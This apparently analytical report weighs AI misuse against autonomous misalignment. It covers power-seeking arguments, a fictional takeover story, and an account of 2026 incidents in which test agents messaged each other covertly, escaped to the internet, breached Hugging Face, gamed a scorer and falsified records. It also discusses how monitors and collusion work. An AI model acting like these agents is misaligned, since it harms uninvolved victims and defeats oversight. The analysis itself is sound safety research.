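The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses the fuzzer as its historical example. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have long found far more flaws than any human could, and anyone can download one. They became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such changes can be painful, as when teenagers brought down major websites in the early days of internet worms.

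The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer can reveal a flaw, but it can't break into a network, find the passwords and steal the files. Mythos Preview carried out every step of such an attack in a simulation. That ability helps an unskilled attacker far more than a list of crashes would.

A larger difficulty is that defending the targets requires thousands of organisations to act, while a safeguard on a closed model requires only one company to act and takes effect the same day. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that American governments have been poor at funding and coordinating their protection. They accept that restricting advanced models may help briefly, but they think improving government would be easier than enforcing lasting control over AI, and that such control has drawbacks of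 its own.

Proposed defences against biological attacks include screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps. These measures make sense because an attacker with a chatbot still has to do the laboratory work. But physical obstacles slow defenders too. If an attacker releases a contagious disease, defenders need months to make a vaccine while the disease keeps spreading. Barak, who is confident about cybersecurity, says he has a much less clear sense of the balance between attack and defence in biology. He would still have AI models refuse dangerous biology requests to "buy time", though he doesn't expect the refusals to hold.

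## The rival argument from autonomous failure

Premise 5 of the argument about misuse is that autonomous failure will come later, is less likely or will do less harm. People who reject it have an argument of their own, which ends with AI systems taking control from humanity for good. It has four premises:

1. People will build AI agents that can plan far ahead and do most intellectual work better than humans.
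2. Some of these agents will have aims that their developers did not intend.
3. Power and resources help with almost any aim, so such agents will try to get them.
4. A capable enough agent, or group of agents, will succeed and leave people powerless.

This argument is about misalignment, so it doesn't cover harm that agents do by mistake.

### How an agent could come to seek power

The first premise rests mainly on commercial incentives. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that developers have strong incentives to build agents rather than tools. A business would rather buy a system that finishes a whole project than one that needs a person to approve each step. Each developer also expects its competitors to sell such a system, so they may all build agents that they would prefer nobody had.

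The second premise is that training may reward something other than what developers wanted. Developers shape a model's aims by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than by writing the aims in directly. In a case of what researchers call reward hacking, an early game-playing agent that was supposed to finish a boat race learned to circle the same targets and collect points indefinitely.

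A model can also learn an aim that fits its training but makes it misbehave later. Suppose that every program that passed its tests during training also worked. The model might have learned to write working programs, or only to make tests pass, and its developers couldn't tell which until somebody gave it faulty tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a worse possibility that Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, described in 2022, in which a model that understands its situation behaves well in training to win its developers' trust, then seizes power after they deploy it.

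The third premise is called instrumental convergence, and its best-known defenders are the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. According to the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, both expect an intelligent system to want to survive, keep its present aims, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wants. Whether a system wants to cure malaria or win at chess, it can't do so after somebody switches it off.

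Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its aims, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it does best by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that learns from rewards does best, for most possible rewards, by keeping many options open, which is a form of power. But developers would never use most possible rewards, and they can reward a model for accepting shutdown. The proof is therefore a better guide to aims chosen at random than to aims that come from careful training.

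The fourth premise requires a system much more capable than people, but the system would not have to rule them. Chin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which AI might dominate people, leave them unable to get what they need, or make the decisions that determine the future. They add that people could lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gained control.

### Whether seizing power would pay

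The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions the third premise by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present his objection, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, and seeking extreme power generally doesn't promote an agent's goal compared with seeking a moderate amount, particularly since the attempt has drawbacks.

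Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's only goal is to cure a disease. It has a 90 per cent chance of success with a laboratory and an ordinary budget, and would have a 95 per cent chance if it controlled the world. But a takeover might fail, and then people would switch the agent off. If the takeover has a 20 per cent chance of failing, the agent's chance of finding the cure by attempting it is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, so it does better to stay in the laboratory. Attempting a takeover improves the agent's chances only if the risk of failure is below about 5 per cent.

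Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system would find a takeover easy. If the chance of failure fell to 1 per cent, the agent in the example would have a 94 per cent chance of finding the cure, which would make the takeover worth attempting. They also expect developers to build agents with open-ended goals. An agent that wants to maximise pleasure, for example, can always use more resources, unlike one that only wants to have fun tonight.

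A defender of Sharadin could say that working directly on a goal usually achieves more than gathering power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an agent could do both, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in less effective ways. They are right, but there is still a risk that a failed takeover would ruin the direct work. Sharadin's objection is therefore strong for agents with limited tasks and a real chance of getting caught, but much weaker for a system that far outclasses humanity, which is the kind the rival argument is about.

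Another objection is that an advanced AI system may have no single goal to maximise. Training could instead give it competing habits that apply in different situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think such a system would still be able to plan, because planning is so useful, and would then notice that power helps. Some people also seek power even though they are not consistent maximisers.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent might let developers correct it, but it could still gather resources for whatever goal it had at the time.

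Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument from instrumental convergence is credible. They think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so can't choose what a system will end up wanting. They mainly compare this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes. People ended up wanting things that had only been correlated with that, such as sweet food, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A superhuman AI could likewise end up with strange aims that leave no place for people. It wouldn't have to hate people to harm them, because they would be in its way or made of materials it could use.

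The book illustrates this with a story, summarised in Windows on Theory, about an AI called Sable. Sable comes to want to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and sends copies of itself out of the company. It then releases a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources. Sable uses these to become more intelligent, and its robots and nanotechnology eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

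Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superhuman system would find some way to win, not that events will happen this way. They compare it to a chess program, which beats an amateur with moves that neither the amateur nor a spectator could have predicted. The comparison assumes that the system is as far ahead of humanity in the real world as the program is ahead of the amateur at chess. But the program can see the whole board and practise millions of times, while Sable can't practise taking over the world.

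Boaz Barak finds a different story, *AI 2027*, much more realistic. In it, each generation of AI helps to build and align the next, until a badly misaligned "Agent 4" secretly makes its successor even more misaligned. The story doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, and it is set inside believable companies and government agencies. Barak doesn't think anyone can rule it out yet, but he expects warning signs if the world is heading that way.

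### Why its holders fear it more than misuse

People who accept this argument think autonomous failure is worse than misuse partly because copies of a model can fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting against the company on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one fails each day, and the company can use the others to help stop it. If they share a flaw triggered by the same event, all 10,000 fail at once about every 27 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the second could be a catastrophe.

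Human conspirators quarrel, lose their nerve and inform on each other. Police can arrest them, and states can threaten retaliation. An AI system that needs no accomplices has no one to inform on it, and the threat of prison would not deter it. But it needs computers and electricity, which people own and can turn off. This is a powerful check until copies of the system are running on machines that nobody knows about.

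The adversary may also be more capable than any human attacker. Barak argues that having more computing power than criminals could help defenders, but it would help much less if the adversary were the defenders' own best model. They would then have to fight it with weaker models or with copies that share its flaw.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to send each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no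 effect on its customers' data or its products.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

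OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but after reading about the test online, they concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Greenblatt found that most of the agents that gave a reason for joining the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

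Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since 12 May, during training. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its importance. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Other incidents were smaller. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 per cent). In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such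 incidents systematically and let independent researchers study the worst ones.

### What the incidents mean for premise 5

None of these incidents is known to have met the threshold for serious harm, so they don't refute the timing claim. If misuse has already caused serious harm in war, it still came first. But the incidents do refute the stronger claim that autonomous failure, unlike misuse, is still far off. In hacking, criminals' use of agents and agents' unauthorised break-ins became public problems within about a year of each other.

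It is harder to say whether misuse or autonomous failure is more likely. Most of the incidents arose in tests, and the Hugging Face agents were working with reduced safeguards on tasks that required them to hack. When OpenAI later gave a model the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. The share of agents that joined the attack in July is therefore a poor guide to how agents behave for customers. But companies run their newest models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer protections, so a failure in a test can have real victims, such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

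The incidents did little damage partly because the agents were only looking for information about a scorer. A criminal with the same access might have destroyed data or demanded money, which supports the view that misuse is the greater worry. The break-in also supports the argument from autonomous failure, because it shows that an agent can attack strangers without a malicious aim.

The evidence on whether copies fail together is mixed. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, treats the July attack as a sign that AI systems may coordinate better and faster than humans. Some agents did sacrifice their own chances on the test to get information for the others. But OpenAI also found that some agents got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, or refused to take part because they judged the hacking wrong. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of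 private data. Copies of a model evidently don't all behave alike, though hundreds can still join the same attack.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the idea that the machines went rogue. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering that would have prevented the break-in. She also thinks talk of autonomy and intent lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. OpenAI's own findings partly support her. The company did not run its monitoring software on these tests, and it estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

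Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who listed AI safety research priorities in Singapore with more than 100 contributors, likewise think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. But they regard behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control. These views are compatible. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, so it was an autonomous failure whether or not the agents had anything like intent. But if Khlaaf is right, ordinary engineering can currently prevent much of the danger, and the incident is weaker evidence that people can't control such systems.

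Outsiders can't determine how easy prevention would have been. METR and Redwood took no payment, but they studied only 7 to 13 July, used about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. The claims that safeguards would have worked come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it can fix the problem.

### Bounded misalignment

Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote about misalignment before the company disclosed the break-in. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", which means that their failures are still related to the task. A model may follow the letter of its instructions but not their intent, or break rules any user would want it to respect in order to finish the task. But it generally doesn't pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own.

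If Barak is right, developers can use some AI systems to monitor others. Suppose each monitor misses one dangerous action in five. Three monitors that fail independently would all miss the same action only 0.8 per cent of the time. If the monitors secretly colluded with the system they were watching, adding more would not help. Barak thinks bounded misalignment rules out such collusion, so developers could even use a monitor stronger than the model it watches.

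The July break-in fits his description in some ways. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes the attack as a benchmark pursued far beyond what the researchers intended. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Agents with different tasks also cooperated against their developer's restrictions, which is close to the collusion Barak doubts. Still, they were all taking the same test, and none of them was assigned to monitor the others. When OpenAI later ran its monitors on records of the incident, the monitors were very effective at flagging what the agents had done.

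The obvious objection is that bounded misalignment may not last. On Windows on Theory, Barak describes it as an informal impression, without defining it precisely, and accepts that scheming could emerge as models improve. He takes some comfort from an OpenAI model that recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could evidently carry out a long plan, yet he sees no sign that such models scheme. The example offers limited reassurance, because a geometry problem gives a model little reason or opportunity to deceive anyone.

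Some people think models already scheme and are too good at it to get caught. Barak replies that developers can monitor models throughout training and catch one scheming while it is still bad at hiding it. That would work if deception develops gradually, but a model that learned to deceive and to hide its deception at about the same time might escape notice.

Even bounded failures could do great harm once AI systems do important work, and Barak is particularly concerned about AI that helps to develop more AI. He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink in that process, because staying exactly the same would be a remarkable coincidence. If each generation passes on 90 per cent of its misalignment to the next, about 12 per cent of the original amount is left after 20 generations. If each passes on 110 per cent, misalignment grows to almost seven times the original amount over the same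 period. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink with enough investment and careful work, but he admits that nobody has shown this yet.

### A review of the evidence on loss of control

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of whether AI systems have the properties that loss of control would require. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. A study with a serious weakness on any of these is rated "speculative", regardless of its result. Studies that call for some caution are rated "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on whether they found evidence for or against the property, and only the best are rated "highly" plausible or implausible. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

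| Property | Studies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: acting and planning independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without human help | 2 | Speculative |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Awareness of its own situation | 6 | Weakly implausible |
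| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that the probability is low. No study was good enough to support a stronger judgement in favour of any property. One study provided strong evidence against a property, a model's awareness of its own situation, because models failed tests designed to rule out memorisation.

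The evidence is broadest for deception, but most of the deception experiments used prompts that pushed the model towards deceiving. The two studies of resistance to shutdown used artificial crises, in which a model might have been playing a role or following what it took to be instructions. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results.

The ratings depend a good deal on how strict the scoring is. Under stricter scoring, all six weakly plausible properties except deception become speculative. Under more generous scoring, agency and deception become highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours dramatic results, so a more neutral selection might have provided weaker evidence.

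The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Its biggest gap is a lack of realistic evidence, which the incidents of 2026 help to fill. Uuk and colleagues had been unsure whether reward hacking would appear without special training or prompts. In the Hugging Face incident, it appeared on another company's servers during a test that nobody had designed to provoke it, which makes the case for reward hacking much stronger. The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems resist shutdown or deceive people. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but mainly to fool the automatic scorer, and that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

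Researchers may be unable to get better evidence about the most dangerous properties responsibly, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system would escape and spread across the internet would have to give it a chance to do so. They would therefore have only weak evidence at this stage whether or not the danger was real. This is a good reason not to be reassured by weak evidence, but it also lets people who believe in the danger explain away almost any failure to find it.

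## Where the two risks overlap and trade off

Nobody at OpenAI planned the Hugging Face break-in, but Hugging Face's engineers would have faced much the same attack if a criminal had ordered it. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) suggests that people stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. He argues that misusing an AI agent means telling it to go and do something, and that what follows looks the same as if the agent had set out by itself, so the two cases differ only in "the very first bit".

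Ngo thinks the distinction between misuse and misalignment doesn't help engineers. A developer monitors users' requests to catch criminals and agents' actions to catch misaligned ones, so many of the tools are the same. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger somebody has planted to change a model's behaviour, is also much like finding a model that behaves well only until it sees an opportunity. An AI system that sends another a message to make it misbehave is doing roughly what a human does in a jailbreak, a request worded to get round a model's refusals.

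Ngo thinks the distinction between misuse and misalignment doesn't help governments, because the size of the actor matters more. People usually discuss biological weapons as a danger from terrorists with open-weight models, but Ngo says military programmes have probably built most of the worst ones. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases the weights, so a government that fears other states might want more open models, to help defenders. The danger from misalignment also depends on scale. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that an army uses everywhere. Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, whichever of them is in charge.

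His argument about engineering is the stronger of the two. OpenAI's monitors flagged the agents' actions in records of the July break-in, and they would presumably have flagged the same actions by a criminal's agents. But the idea of a misaligned coalition fits only attempts to seize power. Ransomware gangs want money, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. The argument also assumes that an agent does the work. Someone who gets advice from a chatbot and then spends a year in a laboratory does nearly all the later work themselves.

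Researchers draw the line between misuse and misalignment in different places. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on the values of AI agents, treats misuse, malfunction and misalignment as three kinds of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. If society's intentions are the standard, a model that helps a terrorist as instructed is misaligned.

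### Five cases

Two questions help to test whether the distinction survives: who supplied the goal, and who could have stopped the harm?

| Case | Who supplied the goal? | Who could have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker directs an agent's intrusion | The hacker | The hacker at any point, or the developer by blocking the account |
| The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI set the test, and the agents came up with the attack | OpenAI |
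| Someone releases an agent to cause havoc | The releaser, but the agent picks the victims | The releaser beforehand, and perhaps nobody afterwards |
| A faction secretly trains a model to serve it | The faction | The faction, or anyone who discovers the loyalty |
| A military agent exceeds its orders | Commanders, but the agent widens the goal | Commanders, if they can still call it off |

The directed intrusion is clearly misuse and the Hugging Face break-in is an autonomous failure, however similar they look to the victim. The agent released to cause havoc fits Ngo's argument much better than either of these. This is misuse, because the person who released it wanted the damage. But if he can't stop the agent, arresting him won't stop it either, and everyone else has the same problem as after a loss of control.

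The faction's model has a secret loyalty, one of the means by which AI could help someone stage a coup. The model is aligned with the faction, but it looks misaligned to the company or ministry that uses it, because it pursues aims that its users never chose. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* presents a hypothetical safety researcher who asks what is new about secret loyalties, since people have studied AI systems with hidden goals for a decade.

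Unlike strange aims that a model develops by accident, a secret loyalty benefits somebody. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this gives defenders a starting point, because they can list the people who might have planted the loyalty and test whether the model treats any of them unusually well. The paper also reports that researchers have already trained secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that tests of the models' answers failed to reveal them.

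The military agent is the hardest to classify. Suppose a commander orders an agent to disable one radar station, and it blacks out the surrounding city because the station draws power from the same grid. As with a mistaken bombing, this is misuse only if the commander knew such errors were likely and accepted them. The agent does the same thing either way, so investigators would have to find out what the commander knew.

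Some harms need both a careless human and a misaligned system. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, who can save his company by buying an AI strategist. He suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. Bob accepts the harm, so his choice looks like misuse. The resulting future satisfies the AI systems' strange aims, so it also looks like misalignment. If a million other businesses would have bought the strategist even if Bob had not, the cause is largely structural.

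*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post, objects that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better and "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. It argues that most of the danger is likely to come from people who are somewhat selfish and will risk a catastrophe for a large personal gain. A commenter replied that it is still natural to ask whether the developers intended the result. The commenter would classify a catastrophe as an accident if a would-be dictator caused it by failing to align his system, because his goals don't matter if he can't make the system pursue them.

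### Why the answers still matter

Courts usually punish people who mean to do harm more severely than people who are careless. Holding a careless company liable requires evidence of what it should have foreseen, whereas the case against a hacker may rest on his own instructions. The person running the agent may also be innocent, because an outsider has hijacked it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the operator's account is still responsible for the session in that case, although the attacker is the immediate cause. Whatever anyone intended, investigators have to trace the agent to an account before they can sort out any of this.

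Deterrence also depends on whether the harmful goal came from a person or from the AI itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that societies prevent deliberate harm partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unattractive, for instance by threatening prison. Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but he risks losing the operation and probably his life if the company might detect the plan and expose it. The same monitoring can catch a misaligned agent, but it won't deter one unless the agent cares about getting caught.

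Google DeepMind separated misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent, because the remedies differ. A developer tries to prevent misuse mainly by keeping dangerous abilities away from the wrong people. It tries to prevent harm from misalignment by training the model better and treating it like an employee it can't fully trust, limiting its access and logging everything it does. Suppose a developer traces 100 break-ins to its agents, and users ordered 80 of them. Banning those users does nothing about the other 20, and training the agents to stay within their tasks does little about the 80 that users ordered.

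The company accepts that the categories overlap, and gives the example of a misaligned system that gets a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. The company expects that defenders will usually benefit from combining the remedies for both. Ngo is therefore right that the distinction matters little for detecting or containing an attack. It matters much more afterwards, when people have to decide whom to punish and what to change.

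### The alignment dilemma

If misuse and misalignment need partly different remedies, a remedy for one could make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment may increase the risk of misuse. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, but an aligned one would do what its controllers want, and they might want to subjugate everyone else. A would-be dictator needs alignment too, because he can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores him.

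The philosopher Simon Friederich made an earlier version of the argument in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023). He contends that misalignment is mainly a transition risk, which almost disappears once developers learn to align AGI and do so. He argues that aligned AGI creates a state risk, which lasts as long as the technology does, because even if its first operators are kind, power may corrupt them or somebody else may replace them.

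Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transition to AGI carries a one-off 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that each year afterwards carries a 0.5 per cent risk that someone abuses aligned AGI catastrophically. The cumulative risk of abuse exceeds the transition risk after about 21 years and reaches 22 per cent after 50. This assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If people built better checks on power in the first decade, the cumulative risk might never reach 10 per cent.

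Friederich's solution is "symbiotic" AGI that serves society across generations and is loyal to no particular operator. He compares it to institutions such as a constitutional court. It would have to resist people who tried to take control of it. That would help if a dictator tried to seize it, but if its values were wrong, it might also resist people trying to correct them. Friederich has become less optimistic. In a note added to an online copy of the paper, he writes that people may have to slow AGI development radically for the transition to go well.

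Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think Friederich goes too far in treating the danger as part of what alignment means. They give three reasons why there is a tradeoff but no strict necessity:

- It matters whom the system is aligned with. If it served the interests of everyone who counts morally, no group would be left for it to subjugate.
- Alignment comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to take over, but not enough to be a reliable accomplice. It could also be the reverse, and combine the worst of both.
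- A system's goals might match its controllers' goals today without following them when they change. Such a system is less useful for a long plot, in which the plotters keep revising their plans, though it may drift into misalignment.

The first reason is weak in practice, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognise. Even if a developer aligned a model with all of humanity, anyone who obtained its parameters could retrain it to serve their own interests.

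How much the tradeoff matters depends partly on whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse. Tom Davidson suggests in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note he calls rough, that a human takeover could be worse, because he expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. But neither would be a random pick, since a person who seizes the world is probably worse than average, and an AI system that seizes it has shown that its good behavior in training was a poor guide to what it would do later.

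### Which techniques make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concentrate on two families of alignment techniques. In one, learning from feedback, people or another AI system rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like those that scored well. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful and honest model is a better assistant for legitimate users, but also for someone planning a poisoning. Training for harmlessness is meant to counteract this, but a small amount of further training can undo its effect. The developers of constitutional AI, one such feedback method, acknowledged that it would also make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

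The other family is representation engineering. Researchers identify the pattern inside a model that corresponds to, say, honesty, and strengthen it directly. The same technique can weaken it. Because it requires access to the model's internals, only the developer or someone who has stolen the model can use it on a closed model, but anyone can use it on an open-weight one.

Safety researchers want corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, so that they can repair a misaligned system. But a system that lets its rightful owner change its goals may also let a thief or a dictator do so.

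Alignment training is also why models refuse criminals. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) predicts that it will make agents turn down many malicious requests, and *alignment is not all you need*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that it could reduce misuse if the most capable models had safeguards that nobody could remove. Suppose alignment makes a model three times as useful to the attackers it helps, but also makes it refuse nine in ten of attackers' requests. Attackers then get 3 × 0.1, or 0.3 times as much help as before, a 70% reduction. If they can remove the refusals, they get three times as much. The tradeoff is therefore much sharper for models that attackers can retrain than for closed ones. Developers and governments can decide what a model refuses, so the tradeoff is also sharper for them than for ordinary users.

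*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for the danger of aligning a system with someone who wants to misuse it. It also describes how progress on alignment could make autonomous failure more likely. A modest improvement might lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, because the system is now safe enough for the developer to profit but not safe enough for society to benefit.

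Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some measures mostly avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which makes jailbreaks harder without giving anyone a new way to steer the model. But a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to redirect. AI control methods are designed for models that may be hostile, and limit the damage they can do, for instance by having other systems monitor them. These methods can also use information about who is using a model and how, which helps against misuse.

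They put most weight on governance. Slowing a race between developers should reduce both dangers, since a company in a hurry neglects its defences against criminals as well as its tests for misalignment. They expect similar benefits from independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on customers' identities. This part of their argument is persuasive, though it depends on a government that isn't planning to misuse AI. They accept that their conclusions about AGI are speculative, and they do not recommend giving up on alignment. Alignment could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough takeovers, even if it always made misuse somewhat easier.

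### Control and distribution

Barak is more interested in how many people should have AI than in alignment, which concerns what a system will do for the people who have it. He describes a choice between control and distribution. Control, such as restricting access to the best models and to research, makes misuse by small groups harder but concentrates power among those who keep access. Distribution means letting many people use AI and making governments and companies reveal more about how they use it. This makes power less concentrated but also puts capable models within reach of more criminals and terrorists.

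Ngo's division between small and large actors leads to the same choice. He worries that it could split people who work on AI safety along party lines, with American Democrats fearing small actors and Republicans fearing large ones.

Barak leans towards distribution and would restrict AI only narrowly, in response to specific, measurable risks. One of his scenarios shows how an attempt to prevent misuse could make war more likely. Terrorists use AI in an attack that falls short of catastrophe, and the American government panics and keeps all new models from the public. Only national security agencies and the companies that build the best systems can then use them. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Each country fears the other, until one thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

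Barak adds that secrecy can hide autonomous failures, because outsiders can't examine systems that only a laboratory or an army uses. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this claim, since most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released. But Barak works for OpenAI, which earns money from wide access to its models.

Distribution works best if the people who have AI can keep each other in check. Friederich doubts that they could deter each other with AGI the way nuclear powers have with their weapons. Everyone knows when a country has used a nuclear bomb, but a country could use AGI against its rivals in many covert and deniable ways, so the rivals wouldn't know exactly when to retaliate.

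### Restricting open-weight models

A ban on publishing the parameters of the most capable models would hinder small groups most. A terrorist who can't build a frontier model would have to use a closed one, which might refuse his requests or report him, or an older open one. But nobody can recall the models that people have already downloaded, and a ban in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere. Google DeepMind likewise notes that if one developer adopts safeguards and others don't, attackers can switch to the others. Since open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by only a few months, a ban that other countries ignored might gain very little time.

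A ban on publishing capable models would hardly affect misuse by the strongest states, which can build, buy or steal models. It could even help them, because journalists, opposition parties and small countries would lose models that they could run without a powerful government's permission. A ban would affect weaker states more. Mali's intelligence service, for instance, runs its surveillance system on local models, out of Anthropic's reach. If nobody had published capable models, a service like that would depend more on foreign companies that could cut it off.

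The ban's effect on autonomous failure is the least certain. Fewer agents would run unmonitored, and a developer that found a dangerous flaw could withdraw the model. But independent researchers use open-weight models to study misalignment, and they would have to rely more on what companies chose to show them. The ban would also do nothing about failures inside the companies, such as the one in July.

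Whether to ban open-weight models might depend on how much a ban would raise the chance of a coup, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that small groups using these models would kill 1,000 people over the next decade, and that a ban would save 500 of them. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that a government uses AI to seize absolute power and kills a million people. If the ban raises that chance to 1.1 per cent, it adds 1,000 deaths on average and does more harm than good. If it raises the chance to only 1.02 per cent, it adds 200, and the ban is worthwhile. Nobody can measure the chance of a coup to within a tenth of a percentage point, so two people could agree about everything that terrorists would do with open-weight models and still disagree about the ban.

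A short delay before publishing a model would be easier to defend than a permanent ban. It would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer, and the public would still get the model eventually. A delay would be most useful for models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests, and limiting it to those models would be close to the narrow kind of restriction that Barak accepts.

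## Comparing the size of the two risks

One way to test the claim that misuse will cause most of the serious harm from AI is to look at the harm so far. Several organisations keep lists of AI incidents.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public and from specialists, and had reached Incident 1618 by August 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). For 988 incidents, it also lists whether a human or an AI system was the main cause and whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal.

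| Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause: AI | 699 | 71% |
| Main cause: human | 281 | 28% |
| Main cause: other | 8 | 1% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intent: other | 12 | 1% |

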